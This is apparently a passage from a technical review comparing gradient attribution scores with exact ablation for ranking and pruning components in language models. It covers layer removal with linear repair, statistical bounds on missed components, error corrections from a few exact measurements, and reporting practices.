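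Exact measurement soon becomes impractical for neurons in language models. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patching all 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B took 125 seconds for a single prompt, while the gradient estimate took 0.29 seconds. At that rate, patching all 42 layers on 100 prompts would take six days. *AtP* counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them all at 1,000 runs per second would take a month.

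### When every removal needs retraining

Retraining can make even a short list of blocks slow to test. If each pruned model needs a day on one GPU, testing 32 blocks takes 32 days, and running each test five times takes 160. A gradient score takes seconds or minutes to compute, as does measuring the loss from each removal without retraining, but neither reliably predicts the loss after retraining.

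Both are more useful for drawing up a shortlist. A researcher could pick eight blocks that score low on either measure, retrain each pruned model for a tenth of the full time, and finish retraining the best two. That takes about 2.6 days instead of 32. This approach relies on early results predicting final ones, as Feng and colleagues found they did in their pruning experiments.

A gradient score can also take account of what happens after removal. Su and colleagues studied a quick repair that replaces the missing layers with a fitted linear formula instead of retraining the model. They divided four language models into groups of two layers and tested every way of removing up to six groups, or up to four in the largest model, for a total of about 53,000 pruned models. Without the repair, the best choice at four or more groups always spread the removals over two or three separate places. With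 the repair, the best choice was a single run of neighboring layers, sometimes with a second elsewhere.

Choosing which layers to remove without considering the repair therefore gave worse models. With 12 of Llama's 32 layers removed, perplexity after repair was 44.1 when the layers were the best choice for plain removal and 35.1 when they were the best choice for removal followed by repair. The intact model's perplexity was 13.7.

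Their gradient score for a run of layers uses the error that remains after the repair. If $\delta_t$ is that error at token t and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss there, the score is

$$s=\sum_t (g_t\cdot\delta_t)^2$$

The score's rank correlation with the exact loss after repair was 0.53 to 0.86, compared with −0.21 to 0.36 for a ranking by similarity. Calculating the score for Llama took 33 seconds, while the search that tested 319 models took 384 seconds. Without squaring, the score ranked layers inconsistently across models, probably because positive and negative products cancelled.

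### Which errors matter for which use

Someone pruning a network needs the bottom of the ranking to be right, and some mistakes there can do much more damage than others. Su and colleagues call a two-layer group critical if removing it alone more than doubles perplexity. Each of their four models had three to five critical groups, usually the first ones, and none of the best sets of removals included any of them.

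The check is short. If the plan is to delete 100 of 10,000 channels, ablating each of those 100 separately takes 100 runs per example. One more run ablates them all together, which also catches components that compensate for each other. Zhang and Wang's reliability score can help decide which low estimates to check first.

A researcher explaining a behavior relies on the top of the ranking. If they say that 20 attention heads produce the behavior, they can ablate all 20 and drop any that don't matter. Important heads with low scores are harder to catch because they aren't on the shortlist. A researcher who misses one can still claim that the listed heads contribute, but not that they are the only ones that do.

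An auditor also needs evidence about the components outside the shortlist. *AtP* describes a test that doesn't require patching them individually. The auditor sets aside the highest-scoring components, 1,024 in the paper's examples, and patches many random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, the auditor compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't.

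Suppose the two averages are 0.50 and 0.48, and their difference of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.01. If the component's true effect were 0.05, the measured difference would be three standard errors below it, and a difference that low happens only about 0.1% of the time. The auditor can therefore be more than 99% confident that the effect is below 0.05. The highest such limit among the components left off the shortlist is an upper limit on the largest effect that the shortlist could have missed.

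The test assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, so it could miss a dormant backup. When it is run over many prompts, it also bounds only the average effect. It could therefore miss a component that matters on one rare kind of prompt, which may be the component the auditor is looking for.

### Finding out why a ranking fails

When a gradient ranking disagrees with the removal losses, the pattern of disagreement often suggests a cause.

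| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Early blocks rank too low | The score leaves out effects through later blocks, or removal is too large a change for a straight-line estimate | Take the gradient at each block's own output, then remove the first few blocks one at a time |
| Large layers always rank highest | Summing absolute values favors layers with more units | Sum the signed products within each layer first, and compare the result with a ranking by size |
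| Scores are near zero but removal losses are large | Saturation, effects that cancel, or a normalization layer just after the scored activation | Look at scores for single examples, then average the gradient over several steps toward the replacement value |
| Agreement vanishes after retraining | The remaining components take over, or every cut did so much damage that the losses barely differ | Try smaller cuts, and retrain briefly after each |
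| Rankings change between data sets | The tasks need different components, or the samples are too small | Compare rankings from two halves of the same data set |

A score that includes effects through later blocks can still misrank the early ones. Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026), in *Output-Aware Block Influence*, multiplied what each block adds to the representation by an average gradient that covers every route to the end of the network, then ranked blocks by the size of the result. The eight blocks they removed using this score were early ones, on average 17% of the way through the network. Removing a single block in that region can raise perplexity more than a hundredfold. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 58.1% to 29.1%, compared with 38.2% when blocks were chosen by similarity. As with LLaMA-7B, the size of the change is a likelier cause of the error than missing routes, so ablating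 the early blocks is the safest test.

When a component's average score is near zero, its scores on single examples help to identify the cause. If those scores are large but have opposite signs, they are cancelling in the average. If they are near zero on every example, the likely cause is saturation, normalization or opposing routes through the network.

Retraining may narrow the differences between cuts without removing them. In one of Su and colleagues' comparisons, two choices of 12 layers to remove from Llama gave perplexities of 94.0 and 34.4 after repair. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, these fell to 39.4 and 27.4. In Qwen3-1.7B, perplexities of 68.7 and 54.3 fell to 34.4 and 34.2. A ranking that correctly predicted the gap in Qwen before fine-tuning would be of little use for predicting the gap afterward.

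Differences between data sets can be real and very large. Su and colleagues chose eight of Llama's layers to remove using Wikipedia text, and the repaired model scored 27.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. When they chose the layers using 285 MMLU questions, the model scored 67.6% on other questions from the test, close to the intact model's 68.4%. Some of the layers that mattered least for predicting Wikipedia text were ones the model needed to answer questions.

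Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, also got different layers when they switched from perplexity on web text to a measure of success on commonsense questions. This switch affected perplexity much more than the choice among seven search methods did. They changed the data and the measure together, so their results don't show which caused the difference.

Small samples can produce similar disagreements. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly and found that a connection's effect varied widely between prompts for the same task. If two halves of one data set give different rankings, a difference between the rankings from two data sets is weak evidence about the tasks.

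### Correcting estimates from a few exact measurements

A researcher who can't ablate every component may still be able to ablate a few hundred. Researchers usually check only the components with the largest estimates. In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang proposed getting more information from each check. Ablating a component measures its effect exactly, which also reveals the error in its gradient estimate, and other components may have similar errors.

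In GPT-2, for example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Components with large errors on one set of prompts also tended to have large errors on another, and the errors were consistently biased away from zero. These patterns led to two corrections, one for a single prompt and one for averages over many prompts.

For a single prompt, the procedure works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every component from one backward pass.
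2. Sort the components by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch a random sample of 64 drawn equally from the groups.
3. Subtract each estimate in the sample from the exact effect, and take the median of these errors.
4. Patch the 192 components outside the sample with the largest estimates.
5. Use the exact effect for the 256 measured components, and add the median error to every other estimate.

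If five errors in the sample are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.60, the median is 0.03, and adding it raises an estimate of 0.10 for an unmeasured component to 0.13. The mean is 0.144 because of the single error of 0.60, so adding it would raise the estimate to 0.244. The median gave lower error than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

Compared with spending the same computing time on checking the largest estimates, the correction reduced error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% for naming who receives an object, 20% for matching verbs to their subjects and 26% for completing facts. On two larger Qwen models, it reduced error by 11% to 24%.

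These gains are in the size of the estimates and may do little for a ranking. Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate leaves their order unchanged, unless the ranking uses absolute values and the estimates have different signs. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, and the original errors were small, totaling less than 2% of the total size of the effects. On the recipient task, with a target error of 1%, the correction was 7.9 times faster than checking alone. It was slower than checking alone on the verb task and missed the target on facts.

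The correction for averages can change the order because each component gets its own adjustment. The researchers made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads, spread over 50 groups of prompts, and calculated the average error in each measured head's gradient estimate. They then added that error to the head's average gradient estimate on new prompts, without further patching. On fact completion, this cut the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, although the measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. Using the 1,600 measurements directly as average effects, without the gradient estimates, gave 6 to 15 times as much error.

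Both corrections can make the results worse if the measured errors aren't typical. For a single prompt, taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates, instead of from a representative sample, gave worse results than checking alone in eight of nine settings. It nearly doubled the error on Gemma's recipient task.

The average correction made Qwen2.5-7B's estimates 52% worse on the recipient task, probably because the researchers had measured heads mainly on prompts where the heads' estimates were large, and the errors there differed from those on other prompts. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. If the true average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an average error of 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 leaves one of 0.15.

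In the cases where it helped, the average correction also needed between about 500 and 2,700 prompts to justify the measurements it requires. For an analysis of 100 prompts, checking the largest estimates was better in every setting. Lower error also doesn't guarantee a better shortlist. In one test of a related method that learned from curvature, the error fell by 11%, but the share of the ten largest effects that the method found fell from 99.2% to 97.0%.

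### What to report

Readers can judge a check of a gradient ranking only if they know what the researchers compared. A report should state:

- the target, the sign convention, the place where the researchers took the gradient, and the order in which they summed, averaged and took absolute values
- what replaced each removed component, whether they removed components singly or together, and how long they retrained
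- the data behind the scores and the data behind the removal losses, with the number of examples in each
- any components they left out or protected, and why
- the rank correlation, the number of components, and how many of the components the score would select are the right ones
- the same results for simple rivals, such as rankings by depth and weight size
- the computing time for the scores and for the removals

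A single correlation also needs a measure of how much it would vary. Méloux and colleagues recommend sampling the original examples with replacement to make new data sets of the same size, then rerunning the whole analysis on each. They did this 100 times and compared the results by dividing the number of connections that two selections share by the number that appear in either. Two shortlists of ten components with eight in common would score 8/12, or 0.67. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends similar comparisons across random seeds, small changes in settings and reworded prompts.

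The most useful addition is a table of every component's score and removal loss. For six blocks, the table has only six rows, and readers can use it to calculate any correlation they prefer, compare the scores with depth, and see whether a misranked block would have made much difference.
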